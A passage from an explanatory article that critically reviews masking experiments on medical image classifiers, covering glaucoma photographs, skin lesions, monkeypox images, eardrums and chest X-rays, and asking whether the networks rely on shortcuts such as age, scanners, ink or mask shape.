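An $R^2$ of zero also doesn't have to mean that the network's estimates had become unrelated to the true ratios. The usual definition is

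$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true ratio for image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's estimate and $\bar{y}$ is the average ratio. Suppose a network's estimates are right on average, and a mask then raises every one of them by the same amount $c$. The order of the eyes stays the same, but $R^2$ falls by $c^2$ divided by the variance of the true ratios.

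We can estimate how large a shift this would take. Always guessing the average ratio gives a mean error of 0.19, so the standard deviation is about 0.24 if the ratios are roughly normally distributed. A shift of 0.11 would then be enough to reduce $R^2$ from 37% to 17%, and 0.21 would reduce it from 77% to zero. We could use correlations to tell how much of the drop in $R^2$ came from such a shift, but Hemelings and colleagues report them only for retrained networks.

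Shifting every prediction by the same amount would not change the AUC. This may be why retraining raised the AUC for glaucoma detection by at most 0.03 at any mask size, but more than doubled the explained variance for the cup-to-disc ratio at a mask size of 60%.

### Why neither curve gives the disc's share

As with ROAR, the curve with retraining shows the minimum amount of information available outside the circle, since a better network might extract more. Without retraining, the curve measures how one particular network responds to a black circle.

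At 60%, the gap between the two curves for the ratio is 20 percentage points. The area around the disc contains information that the original network didn't use when the circle was present. The network may never have learned to use that information, or the circle may have interfered with what it had learned. Retraining fixes both problems, so we can't tell from the gap which one occurred.

These experiments can't determine what share of the original network's performance came from the disc. In the second family of masks, a network trained and tested with only the central 30% of the width visible explained 77% of the variance in the ratio, as much as one given the whole photograph. Hiding the surroundings therefore didn't reduce performance, while hiding the centre reduced it by 40 points, to 37%. Those 37 points are available from either region, so the original network could have obtained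 them from the disc, the surroundings or both.

The original network's drop from 77% to 17% doesn't settle the matter either, because it includes any disruption caused by the circle itself. Hemelings and colleagues trained their networks with cutout, which blanks out random patches of the training images, so the original network had seen images with hidden areas, but none with a large black circle over the disc.

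A sham circle away from the disc would help to measure the disruption. Because the photographs are centred on the disc, a sham that fits beside an average disc can be at most about 38% of the image's width. A 60% sham would overlap the disc or run off the picture. It would therefore make sense to run this comparison at 20% and 30%, since a circle of either size placed over the disc already covers most or all of it.

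### Could the networks be detecting age?

Hemelings and colleagues think that the masked networks detect thinning of the retinal nerve fibre layer, a sheet of nerve fibres around the disc that glaucoma damages. They averaged saliency maps over all the test photographs. As the circle grew, the maps increasingly highlighted areas outside the disc where this layer is thickest. This fits their explanation, but the highlighted areas could also contain other cues, such as blood vessels.

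One rival explanation is that the rest of the photograph reveals the patient's age. Age correlates with glaucoma at 0.56 in the Leuven data, and the difference between the youngest and oldest patients is very large.

| Age | Share of the data | Share with glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 8% | 0% |
| 20 to 39 | 9% | 3% |
| 40 to 59 | 22% | 44% |
| 60 to 79 | 45% | 71% |
| 80 and over | 15% | 82% |

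Networks can estimate age from this kind of photograph. In *Macula- Versus Disc-Centered Fundus Photography* (2026), the mean error for photographs centred on the disc was 7.77 years, which is small compared with the 21-year standard deviation of the Leuven patients' ages. Some of the cues lie outside the disc. *Accelerated retinal ageing and multimorbidity in middle-aged and older adults* (2025) reports that the areas around blood vessels contributed most to one network's estimates. Saliency maps in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2026) highlight the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision, and part of the disc.

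Hemelings and colleagues argued that the networks probably used age only "to a limited degree", because the networks' performance was higher than the correlation between age and glaucoma. But these numbers are on different scales, since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a correlation of zero.

A fairer comparison is the AUC of age alone. Ranking everyone by the five age groups in the table, with ties counted as half, gives an AUC of about 0.78. Exact ages would probably do a little better. (A correlation of 0.56 would give about 0.83 if ages were normally distributed, with the same spread, among people with and without glaucoma.) The masked networks' 0.87 is higher than either figure, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for much of the improvement over guessing. The external test doesn't rule this out, because glaucoma is generally more common in older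 people and a network that detects age could do fairly well in many places.

A network given only a spot 1% as wide as the image achieved an AUC of 0.67 for glaucoma, but a spot of the same size gave an $R^2$ of only 1% for the cup-to-disc ratio. Something other than the size of the cup must therefore help to predict glaucoma in these data. It could be the colour of damaged tissue, but it could also be a sign of age.

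The results for the ratio are much harder to attribute to age. The ratio's correlation with age is only 0.29, so a straight-line relationship with age explains about 8% of its variance, compared with the masked network's 37%. A curved relationship would add little, since the average ratio rises fairly steadily from 0.53 in patients under 20 to 0.77 in those aged 80 and over. This is good evidence that the area around the disc contains information about the ratio beyond the patient's age. Some of that information might come from severe short-sightedness, which changes how the disc and its surroundings look. Hemelings and colleagues had no data on short-sightedness.

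They call their findings "the first irrefutable evidence" that networks can detect glaucoma from outside the disc. This claim is reasonable if detecting glaucoma means predicting the diagnosis. They also conclude that the networks identify damage caused by glaucoma, but to support this they would need to rule out age more convincingly.

A later paper by the same group, *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2023), gives an indirect hint. They tested the two kinds of unmasked network on photographs from an Australian population study. The glaucoma classifier's AUC was only 0.76, while the network trained on the cup-to-disc ratio achieved 0.97 when they used its estimates to detect glaucoma. They credit the graded labels, which contain information about the severity of the disease as well as its presence.

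Age may also have contributed to the difference. Everyone in the Australian study was at least 49, so recognising young people, who almost never had glaucoma in the Leuven data, could no longer improve the classifier's performance. Learning age would have been less useful to the network trained on the ratio. That network's scores still had a correlation of 0.48 with age in another collection, though any good glaucoma detector's scores would correlate with age to some extent. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it didn't involve masking the disc.

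Researchers could test directly whether the masked networks detect anything besides age, without any new training. They could take the networks' existing scores and calculate the AUC only between patients of similar age, for example within five years of each other. A network that detected only age would have an AUC little above 0.5. There should be enough patients for this, since the 60-to-79 group alone probably includes over 300 of the 723 in the test split, about 70% of them with glaucoma.

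Researchers should match patients on their real ages, not on ages a network has estimated from the photographs. In *Fundus-Derived Predicted Age Acceleration in Glaucoma Patients Using Deep Learning* (2025), a network estimated higher ages for eyes with glaucoma than for those of matched patients without it. In one pair of 73-year-old women, it estimated 77.8 years for the woman with glaucoma and 72.2 for the other. Matching on estimated age would therefore remove some signs of the disease along with the signs of age.

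## Hiding the lesion from a skin cancer classifier

Hemelings and colleagues took their networks' success without the optic disc as a sign that glaucoma is visible elsewhere in the eye. Skin cancer researchers have run a similar experiment but concluded that their image collections contain misleading cues.

Hiding the lesion serves as a negative control, a test that should find nothing. If a chemist tests pure water for lead and gets a positive result, the bottle or the equipment is at fault. For a classifier, researchers hide everything that should matter for the diagnosis, train and test new networks on what remains, and compare the AUC with the 0.5 expected from guessing. An AUC clearly above 0.5 shows that the remaining pixels, or the masks themselves, contain information about the label. Researchers can call that information a shortcut only if they also know that nothing medically relevant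 was left in the picture.

### Four versions of each photograph

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) ran this control on dermoscopic images, which are close-up photographs taken through a skin microscope. The networks had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles and another harmless growth. The study used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection from clinics in several countries, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching resource for doctors.

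They removed the information that dermatologists use in stages.

1. The first version is the full photograph.
2. In the second, the lesion is black but its outline and the surrounding skin remain.
3. In the third, a black rectangle covers the lesion, which hides the shape of its border.
4. In the fourth, the rectangle measures at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, or 70% of the area. This is meant to hide the lesion's size as well.

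Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same version of the images. They split each collection at random ten times, with 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. They also trained networks on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas. As a check, they trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.5.

A follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), lists the AUCs and adds a useful variation in which everything outside the lesion is replaced with the average of the training images, so the background is the same in every picture.

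| Version | ISIC | ISIC, average background | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Lesion black, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
| Rectangle over at least 70% | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

The AUC on ISIC was still 0.711 with at least 70% of the image hidden, compared with 0.863 for full photographs. The result on the Atlas was about the same, so the networks can't simply have memorised near-copies of the test images.

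Bissoto and colleagues found it shocking that this AUC was higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on ISIC images. The comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, and the choice of images strongly affects the AUC. A standard checklist that doctors use to score lesions had an AUC of 0.917 on the Atlas. Bissoto and colleagues attribute that result to the selection of clear teaching examples.

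### How much the rectangle reveals

The large rectangle doesn't hide the lesion's size completely. A lesion too big for the 250-pixel square gets a bigger rectangle, and an off-centre lesion gets an off-centre one. Rong and colleagues measured this leakage of information through the mask's shape in ROAR. The test with black images couldn't detect it, because a completely black image has no visible rectangle.

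When the lesion is covered and every image has the same average background, the images differ only in the rectangle's size and position. The AUC was then 0.598, compared with 0.711 with the real background. This difference of 0.113 is large compared with the variation of about 0.02 between runs, so the visible strip of skin around the rectangle must contain information too.

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) tested the size of the mask more directly in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used no network and took the share of the image that the mask covered as the melanoma score.

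| Score | ISIC | Hospital in Modena |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the lesion's outline | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Area of the rectangle | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Area of the rectangle, at least 70% | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Their ISIC test set had 10,426 images, mostly different from those of Bissoto and colleagues, yet the 0.62 is close to the 0.598 from the average background. (They quote the 2019 result as 0.774 in one place and 0.712 in another. The second figure is the right one for the largest rectangle.)

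Bolelli and colleagues conclude that the experiments used to claim strong bias don't support that claim. They are right that an AUC of 0.71 need not come from rulers or ink, and that much of it can come from size. But size doesn't explain the 0.113 that the real background added to the AUC.

It's also debatable whether a lesion's size in the picture is a legitimate cue. Doctors consider a lesion's diameter, but they photograph lesions at different magnifications, so a lesion that fills the frame is not necessarily large. Bolelli and colleagues accept this and suggest that melanomas fill more of the frame partly because their irregular shapes are hard to fit in. The cue also worked on the Modena images, so it isn't peculiar to ISIC, but it could fail in a clinic that zooms in on every mole.

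Networks don't seem to need the cue when the lesion is visible. When Bolelli and colleagues cropped or padded the images so that each lesion filled 80% of the frame, one network's AUC on ISIC went from 0.967 to 0.972 and another's from 0.957 to 0.955. The outline is also informative, since networks given only the lesion's silhouette reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 on ISIC and about 0.70 on the Modena images.

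### Rulers, ink, dark corners or skin

In their 2020 paper, Bissoto and colleagues looked for the cues in the background by labelling every image by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel that doctors put on the skin, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Networks could detect all seven when 90% of each ISIC image was hidden, with AUCs from 0.71 for gel bubbles to 0.98 for patches.

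However, each artefact had only a modest correlation with the diagnosis. A network may be able to add up many weak cues, but Bissoto and colleagues think the main cues are more probably subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't spot. The strength of the correlations may also depend on the images. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between lesion type and artefacts such as black frames and ruler marks.

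Bissoto and colleagues also built a "trap set", in which the artefacts were strongly linked to one diagnosis in the training images and to the opposite diagnosis in the test images. The same kind of network as before had an AUC of only 0.526 on the test images. This shows that a network will use artefacts that predict the label well. It is weaker evidence that networks use them in ordinary ISIC images, where the links between artefacts and diagnosis are modest.

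The skin itself might also be informative. The 2019 paper calls this unlikely because the medical rules for diagnosing melanoma use nothing outside the lesion. But those rules only list what doctors look for. Skin can show age and sun damage, both of which are related to melanoma, and a network could use them as the glaucoma networks may have used age. Matching patients by age, as with glaucoma, would test part of this explanation. (Researchers have also asked a radiologist to read masked chest X-rays, to find out whether an expert could still diagnose anything from them.)

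### Hiding the border instead

If the edges of the images contain cues, does a network lose accuracy without them? Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, covered the outer 30% of each image, roughly the reverse of the 2019 experiment. They also tried a circular mask that hides the corners and a mask that follows the lesion's outline with a small margin. They repeated these tests in *Crop it, but not too much*, a later paper. Both papers use 7,818 images from a different part of ISIC, and they train new networks for each mask. These are the average AUCs over ten splits:

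| Visible part of the image | Earlier paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| All but the outer 30% | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| Central circle | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| Lesion with a small margin | 0.930 | 0.935 |

In the earlier paper, hiding the border lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and Nunnari and colleagues concluded that this confirmed a bias at the border. In the later paper, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and they wrote that their result seemed to contradict Bissoto and colleagues. They don't explain the change. Both papers also cover two smaller collections, but the two papers report identical results there for the border and circular masks, so these don't provide a second test.

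The significance tests also call for some caution, because they treat the ten splits as independent although any two share most of their training images. The safest reading is that hiding the border reduces the classifier's performance little, if at all, when the lesion is visible.

This is compatible with the 2019 result. Bissoto and colleagues showed that a network can learn something from the edges when it has nothing better, while Nunnari and colleagues showed that a network can do almost as well without them. Neither experiment measures how much a network trained on full images uses the edges, which would require masking the edges for that same network. (Nunnari and colleagues quote the 2019 AUCs as 0.74 with the lesion hidden and 0.88 with full images. These are not the ISIC figures, and may come from the experiment within the Atlas.)

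The skin right next to the lesion seems to matter more. In the later paper, cropping the image to a rectangle around the lesion raised the AUC from 0.944 to 0.961. Blacking out the skin inside that rectangle lowered it to 0.915. Nunnari and colleagues suggest that a network needs an "area of alternative attention", some healthy skin to focus on when it classifies a lesion as harmless. They base this on saliency maps, which tended to highlight the skin in images of moles and the lesion in images of melanoma.

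A drop in performance after hiding healthy skin is not good evidence of a shortcut, because there are simpler explanations. The skin next to a lesion shows how sharply the lesion ends, which doctors also consider, and the automatic outlines may have cut off parts of some lesions.

### Drawing on the skin

A suspected cue is easier to test by adding it than by hiding everything else. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, did this with gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink next to them. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. A commercial network approved as a medical device in Europe then classified all three versions.

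| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly cleared (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms among the 107 moles from 17 to 58. The AUC fell by only 0.047, probably because the ink also raised the scores of melanomas and so preserved much of the ranking. A clinic with a fixed cut-off would still have sent dozens more people with harmless moles for further tests.

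This paired design uses a trained network, so it measures how that network behaves rather than just what a new one could learn. The ink was on real skin, which avoids the unnatural look of a digital mask.

The totals also give bounds on the probability of sufficiency from the section on Tian and Pearl. The network classified 90 moles as benign when they had no ink. Between 41 and 58 of these must have become false alarms with ink, so the probability that ink was sufficient for a false alarm was between 0.46 and 0.64.

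Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned the association because markings were common in its melanoma training images. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The network might react to any strong line near a mole, so a sham control would also have helped, such as similar marks in a colour surgeons never use.

Cropping left only 3 false alarms, compared with 17 in the photographs without ink, so it did more than undo the effect of the ink. It also removed other surroundings and made the lesion larger in the frame, which fits the gain Nunnari and colleagues found from cropping. Ink is probably not the only such cue. *Skin Deep Unlearning* describes a later study by Winkler's group that found a similar level of bias from rulers.

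### Monkeypox without the rash

A 2022 preprint presented a network for diagnosing monkeypox from photographs of skin. The network's creators had collected the images using Google, without medical review. Of these, 43 were labelled monkeypox, 47 chickenpox, 17 measles and 54 normal. In *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images*, Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023) covered the blisters and rashes with rectangles and trained the same type of network on the covered images.

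| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy with the rash hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeypox or chickenpox | 97% | 94% |
| Monkeypox or anything else | 88% | 91% |

Accuracy makes performance on the second task look better than it is, because always answering "not monkeypox" would be right for 73% of the original images. Vega and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share of images labelled as monkeypox that did show monkeypox. It was 90% in the first task and 75% in the second.

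The experiment shows that the labels could be predicted without the rash, so the original network's accuracy is no evidence that it could diagnose monkeypox. The researchers conclude that this network had not learned to recognise the disease, but the experiment can't show that, since a network trained on images with visible rashes may use the rashes.

The rectangles may account for some of the result. Their number and positions follow the rash, which could help the classifier tell monkeypox from chickenpox. Normal skin has no rash to cover, so the presence of a rectangle alone could help in the second task. The small differences from the original accuracies are also hard to interpret, because Vega and colleagues had to reconstruct the procedure without the preprint's code.

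### Eardrums from three countries

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, avoided most of this problem by using masks of a fixed size. They covered the eardrum in photographs of the inside of the ear with a black ellipse, either 90% or 100% as wide and high as the image. The larger one hides about 79% of the picture, leaving mainly the corners. They trained four types of network to tell normal from abnormal ears in collections from Chile, Ohio and Türkiye. These are the average AUCs of the four:

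| Training collection | Full images | 90% ellipse | 100% ellipse | 100% ellipse, tested on the other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Ohio 0.68, Türkiye 0.48 |
| Ohio | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Chile 0.46, Türkiye 0.50 |
| Türkiye | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.53 | Chile 0.50, Ohio 0.55 |

When the larger ellipse hid the eardrum, the AUC on the Turkish collection was close to chance, as it should be for a negative control. With full images, the Turkish collection had the lowest AUC, but the networks trained on it did best on the other collections, averaging 0.91 on the Chilean collection and 0.82 on the one from Ohio.

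Near-duplicate images explain part of the Chilean result. The dataset's 880 images came from only 180 patients, and 52% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training split. With the 90% ellipse, Xu and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.88 for test images with a near-duplicate and 0.61 for the rest.

These figures can't all be right, however. The AUC is the share of pairs of abnormal and normal images that a network ranks correctly. One network had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.60 in the two groups. Given the sizes of the groups, its overall AUC could be at most 0.90, even if it ranked every pair across the groups correctly, but the reported value is 0.94. Near-duplicates probably inflated the results, though by an uncertain amount.

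In the Ohio collection, only 6 of the 72 test images had near-duplicates, so something else must explain the high AUC there. Xu and colleagues found two styles of photograph. All 117 images in one style showed normal ears, while most of the 90 in the other showed fluid behind the eardrum. Normal images usually included the whole eardrum, and abnormal ones often showed only part of it. Some of the remaining information could still be medical, because the eardrum may extend beyond the ellipse in a close-up.

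Ear wax is another possible medical cue, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation. It counts as abnormal in these data, and it lies in the ear canal, which the ellipse may leave partly visible. However, wax appears in a third of the abnormal Chilean images and 40% of the abnormal Turkish ones, and the networks found almost nothing to use in the Turkish images.

Xu and colleagues also trained a simple model on one number, the variation in colour saturation across each image. Trained on Chilean images, it had an AUC of 0.89 in Chile and 0.87 in Ohio. They attribute this performance to lighting and camera settings, and warn that testing on another hospital's images may not expose a shortcut that both collections share. The warning is sound, but they calculated saturation from unmasked images, so diseased eardrums could also have contributed to this performance.

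## Training and testing on chest X-rays with and without the lungs

In most of the skin and ear experiments, researchers trained new networks on masked images, so the results don't show how a network trained on whole images responds to a mask. Sourget and colleagues, who posted their study in December 2024 and published a revised version in May 2025, tested both kinds of network. They trained networks on five versions of each image collection and tested every network on all five.

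Their chest X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. They dropped side views, unusable labels and images without a reliable lung outline, which left 93,203 images. The outlines came from software, not from radiologists. These are the five versions:

1. The full image.
2. No lungs: the mask follows the outline of the lungs and hides them.
3. No lungs, box: a rectangle hides both lungs and whatever lies between them, including the heart.
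4. Only lungs: everything outside the outline disappears.
5. Only lungs, box: everything outside the rectangle disappears.

### Reading a five-by-five table

The results for each disease form a table with a row for each version used in training and a column for each version used in testing. Each cell gives the average AUC of five networks, each trained on a different selection of the training images.

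The diagonal contains the networks tested on the version they were trained on, which is all that Bissoto and colleagues measured for skin lesions. A high AUC there means that this version of the image contains information about the label. (Sourget and colleagues say the same of Hemelings and colleagues, but that overlooks the glaucoma networks tested on covers they had not seen in training.)

Each row shows how one kind of network performed on all five versions of the test images. The row for networks trained on full images is the most similar to the dog trials, because it shows how removing part of the image affects an ordinary classifier.

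Each column shows results for five kinds of network on the same test images, so any difference within a column must come from training. If an ordinary network fails on lungs-only images but a network trained on such images does well, the images contain the information needed to classify them, but the ordinary network can't use it in that form.

### Fluid around the lungs

For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, Sourget and colleagues found the following AUCs for networks trained on full images:

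| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| No lungs | 0.86 |
| Only lungs | 0.47 |
| Only lungs, box | 0.91 |

The AUCs on the diagonal were all between 0.85 and 0.93. Hiding the lungs lowered the ordinary networks' AUC by at most 0.07, but when shown only the lungs, they did no better than chance. They also did better without the lungs than with only the lungs for the other four conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and air around the lung (pneumothorax). Sourget and colleagues took this as support for their suspicion that the networks use shortcuts.

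The ordinary networks had an AUC of 0.47 on the lungs-only test images, while networks trained on lungs-only images had an AUC of at least 0.85. The lungs and their outline therefore contain plenty of information. Either the ordinary networks never learned to use it, or the blank surroundings stopped them from doing so.

The network may have failed on images of the lungs alone because removing the surroundings made them too unlike normal X-rays. The lungs fill less than half of a typical chest X-ray, so removing everything else changes the image more than removing the lungs. Sourget and colleagues compared the 1,024 numbers that an ordinary network passes to its final layer for the full and masked versions of an image. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity for images with effusion was 0.90 without the lungs, 0.86 with the box around the lungs and 0.73 with the lungs alone.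 The researchers advise caution in interpreting these figures, which partly reflect how many pixels the two versions share.

### What a tight outline cuts off

A more basic problem is that the fluid in an effusion collects outside the lungs, in the pleural space between the lung and the chest wall. A mask that follows the visible edge of the lung could leave the fluid in the "no lungs" image and remove it from the "only lungs" image. A detector that correctly relied on the fluid could then also score 0.86 on the first and 0.47 on the second.

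Tight outlines also miss some of the lung. Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (*Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks assessed by comparison*, 2024) used CT scans of 55 healthy people to make synthetic X-rays for which they knew the lungs' true extent. Two radiologists outlined the lungs on these X-rays in the usual way, along the edges of the heart and diaphragm. The outlines missed 27.3% of the lung volume on average, and 32.9% for the left lung, because lung tissue extends behind other organs. Software that draws outlines the same way would leave some lung visible in the "no lungs" images. The hard edge of the mask can also disturb features just inside the outline.

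Using the rectangle instead of the outline restores the borders and raises the AUC from 0.47 to 0.91. But the rectangle also restores the heart, the spine and any medical devices between the lungs, so this result doesn't show that the borders caused the increase.

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, trained separate networks on full X-rays, on lungs with a narrow margin and on lungs with a wide margin. The narrow margin lowered performance on abnormalities such as nodules and pneumonia, and the wide margin recovered part of the loss. Each network was trained and tested with the same masking, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the loss. However, the data were split by image rather than by patient, so X-rays of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets, and some of the benefit of a wider view could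 come from recognising patients.

Sourget and colleagues also enlarged the outline in steps while testing the ordinary networks. With only the lungs visible, the AUC did not come close to its value on full images until the outline had expanded by a factor of 50 on their scale. With the lungs hidden, the largest fall in AUC for most conditions came at a factor of 100 or more, when the mask covered most of the picture. For pneumonia, an infection of the lung itself, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until nothing remained visible.

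This is the best evidence in the study that ordinary networks can predict disease from something well away from the lungs, because the mask should have covered the pleural space and the borders long before it reached that size.

### Age, scanners and pacemakers

Sourget and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, to find out how much they could predict without an image. Its AUC was 0.72 for effusion, and ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. Every kind of network on the diagonal did better, so these three facts are unlikely to fully explain the networks' results. They could still explain a large part, since 0.72 is well over halfway from guessing (0.5) to the 0.85 at the bottom of the diagonal for effusion.

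An enlarged heart is a cleaner negative control than effusion because the rectangle hides the heart. Networks trained and tested with the rectangle in place still scored higher than the 0.77 obtained from age, sex and beam direction.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested systems that answer yes-or-no questions about X-rays. As a baseline, a language model given only the question was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the five systems given both the question and the X-ray.

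The scanner is another candidate. PadChest images come from two makes of scanner, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists how many images of each condition came from each make. Each make supplied about half of all the images, but 344 of the 383 images with pneumothorax came from one of them. A model given only the make would have an AUC of about 0.70 for pneumothorax and about 0.51 for an enlarged heart, which was about equally common on both.

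Images from one make of scanner also have an "R" marker in the corner, which stays visible in the "no lungs" images. Scanners can also differ in their noise, which covers the whole image, including the lungs. Masking a different region would not remove this shortcut, which could raise every AUC on the diagonal.

Sourget and colleagues looked for visible cues with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each region contributes to a prediction by hiding regions in many combinations. For an enlarged heart, SHAP highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart. In images without lungs, it highlighted areas near the edge for no reason they could see. They don't say whether they kept all of each patient's images in the same split, so some networks may also have benefited from recognising patients.

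### Enlarging the mask for one diagnosis

The eye photographs gave a more reassuring result at first. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs from three cameras, which five experts had labelled for glaucoma. These are the AUCs on the diagonal:

| Training and test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.68 |
| No disc | 0.58 |
| No disc, box | 0.44 |
| Only disc | 0.78 |
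| Only disc, box | 0.64 |

Without the optic disc, the networks performed close to chance, as expected if glaucoma is visible only in the disc. Hemelings and colleagues found much more information outside the disc, but they had about ten times as many photographs. The Chákṣu networks had an AUC of 0.68 on full images, which suggests that they hadn't learned the task well, so their failure without the disc is weak evidence that nothing useful remained.

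The bottom rows of this table show the counterparts of the two lungs-only versions. The AUC was 0.14 lower with the box than with the exact outline. Lost pixels can't explain this, because the box contains every pixel of the disc plus a little more. The outline itself may have helped, because it shows the disc's size and shape very clearly.

Sourget and colleagues tested this by enlarging the mask for only one class. For networks trained on the disc alone, a larger mask leaves a larger area visible. When they enlarged it only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0 at every enlargement they tried, meaning the networks ranked every eye with glaucoma above every healthy one.

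The AUC of a network that compared the cup with the disc should have fallen instead, because a larger visible area makes the cup look relatively smaller, which is a sign of health. Networks trained without the disc were also sensitive to size. Their AUC rose as the covers on the glaucoma photographs grew, until the covers became very large.

Disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, although doctors also tend to mistake large healthy discs for diseased ones. Disc size varies between populations, so a network with this weakness could make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

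The test doesn't show how much of the original 0.78 came from size. To measure that, Sourget and colleagues could have used the disc's area as the score, as Bolelli and colleagues did with skin lesions. Enlarging the area also added a ring of tissue that the networks had never seen in training, so the test changed more than size. But it does reveal a weakness that hiding the disc could not, because the misleading cue is in the disc region itself.

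### The same networks on other hospitals' images

Shortcuts are often specific to one collection, so Sourget and colleagues expected networks trained without the lungs or the disc to do badly on images from other collections. They tested all the chest networks on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, an American collection, and the glaucoma networks on 18,000 photographs from another source. In this table, "region" means the lungs or the disc.

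| Trained on | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| No region | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| No region, box | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Only region | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Only region, box | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The networks trained without the lungs did badly on the external images, but so did most of those trained on the lungs alone, which couldn't use shortcuts elsewhere in the picture. This is probably because all the external images were full images. A network trained without lungs was therefore tested on images that came from a new hospital and also showed lungs, which its training images had not.

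The heart stays visible when the lungs are masked along their precise outline, so a network trained on those images could have learned to detect an enlarged heart by measuring it. Its external AUC was only 0.54. The network may have learned a shortcut peculiar to PadChest, or the lungs in the external images may have disrupted its predictions because it had not seen lungs in training. Masking the external images in the same way as the training images would help distinguish these explanations. The result for networks trained without lungs and tested on full PadChest images would also help, since it shows how much unfamiliar lungs reduce performance without a change of hospital.

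The row for full images is easier to interpret because it involves no mask. For effusion, the AUC fell from at least 0.85 on PadChest to 0.72, so the PadChest figure can't be treated as a measure of how well the network detects fluid in general. The patients, equipment and labelling method all changed too, so the fall doesn't establish that shortcuts were the cause.

### Asking a radiologist

If a masked X-ray still shows real signs of disease, an expert might be able to find them. Sourget and colleagues gave 75 X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience, three for each combination of condition and version. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and he found 2. Both were in images with the precise outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which was still clearly visible.

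This makes it unlikely that the masked images contained many obvious signs, including fluid left visible by a tight outline, but it is much weaker evidence against subtle signs. With one reader and 35 instances, the 95% interval for his detection rate is about 1% to 19%, even if we treat the instances as independent. He also found the full images difficult, partly because he didn't know the direction of the beam.

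The resident's result isn't comparable with an AUC either. A network can have a high AUC by scoring diseased patients only slightly higher than others, while a cautious doctor who sees no lungs may reasonably decline to diagnose anything. A fairer test would show the resident two masked X-rays, one with effusion and one without, and ask which is more likely to have it. His share of correct answers over many pairs would estimate his AUC.

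Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out either the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding or an equal area elsewhere, a sham mask that Sourget and colleagues did not use. Three radiologists read the same altered images as the systems. The readers could do the task, as two of them scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems.

Another of their interventions replaces the X-ray with another patient's, so every image is a real X-ray with no blank patches. Four of the systems clearly used the image. They changed between 48% and 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, and between 18% and 26% when it had the same label. Ideally these figures would be 100% and 0%. Swapping the whole image can't show which part of it matters.

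### Covering the label and leaving the bones

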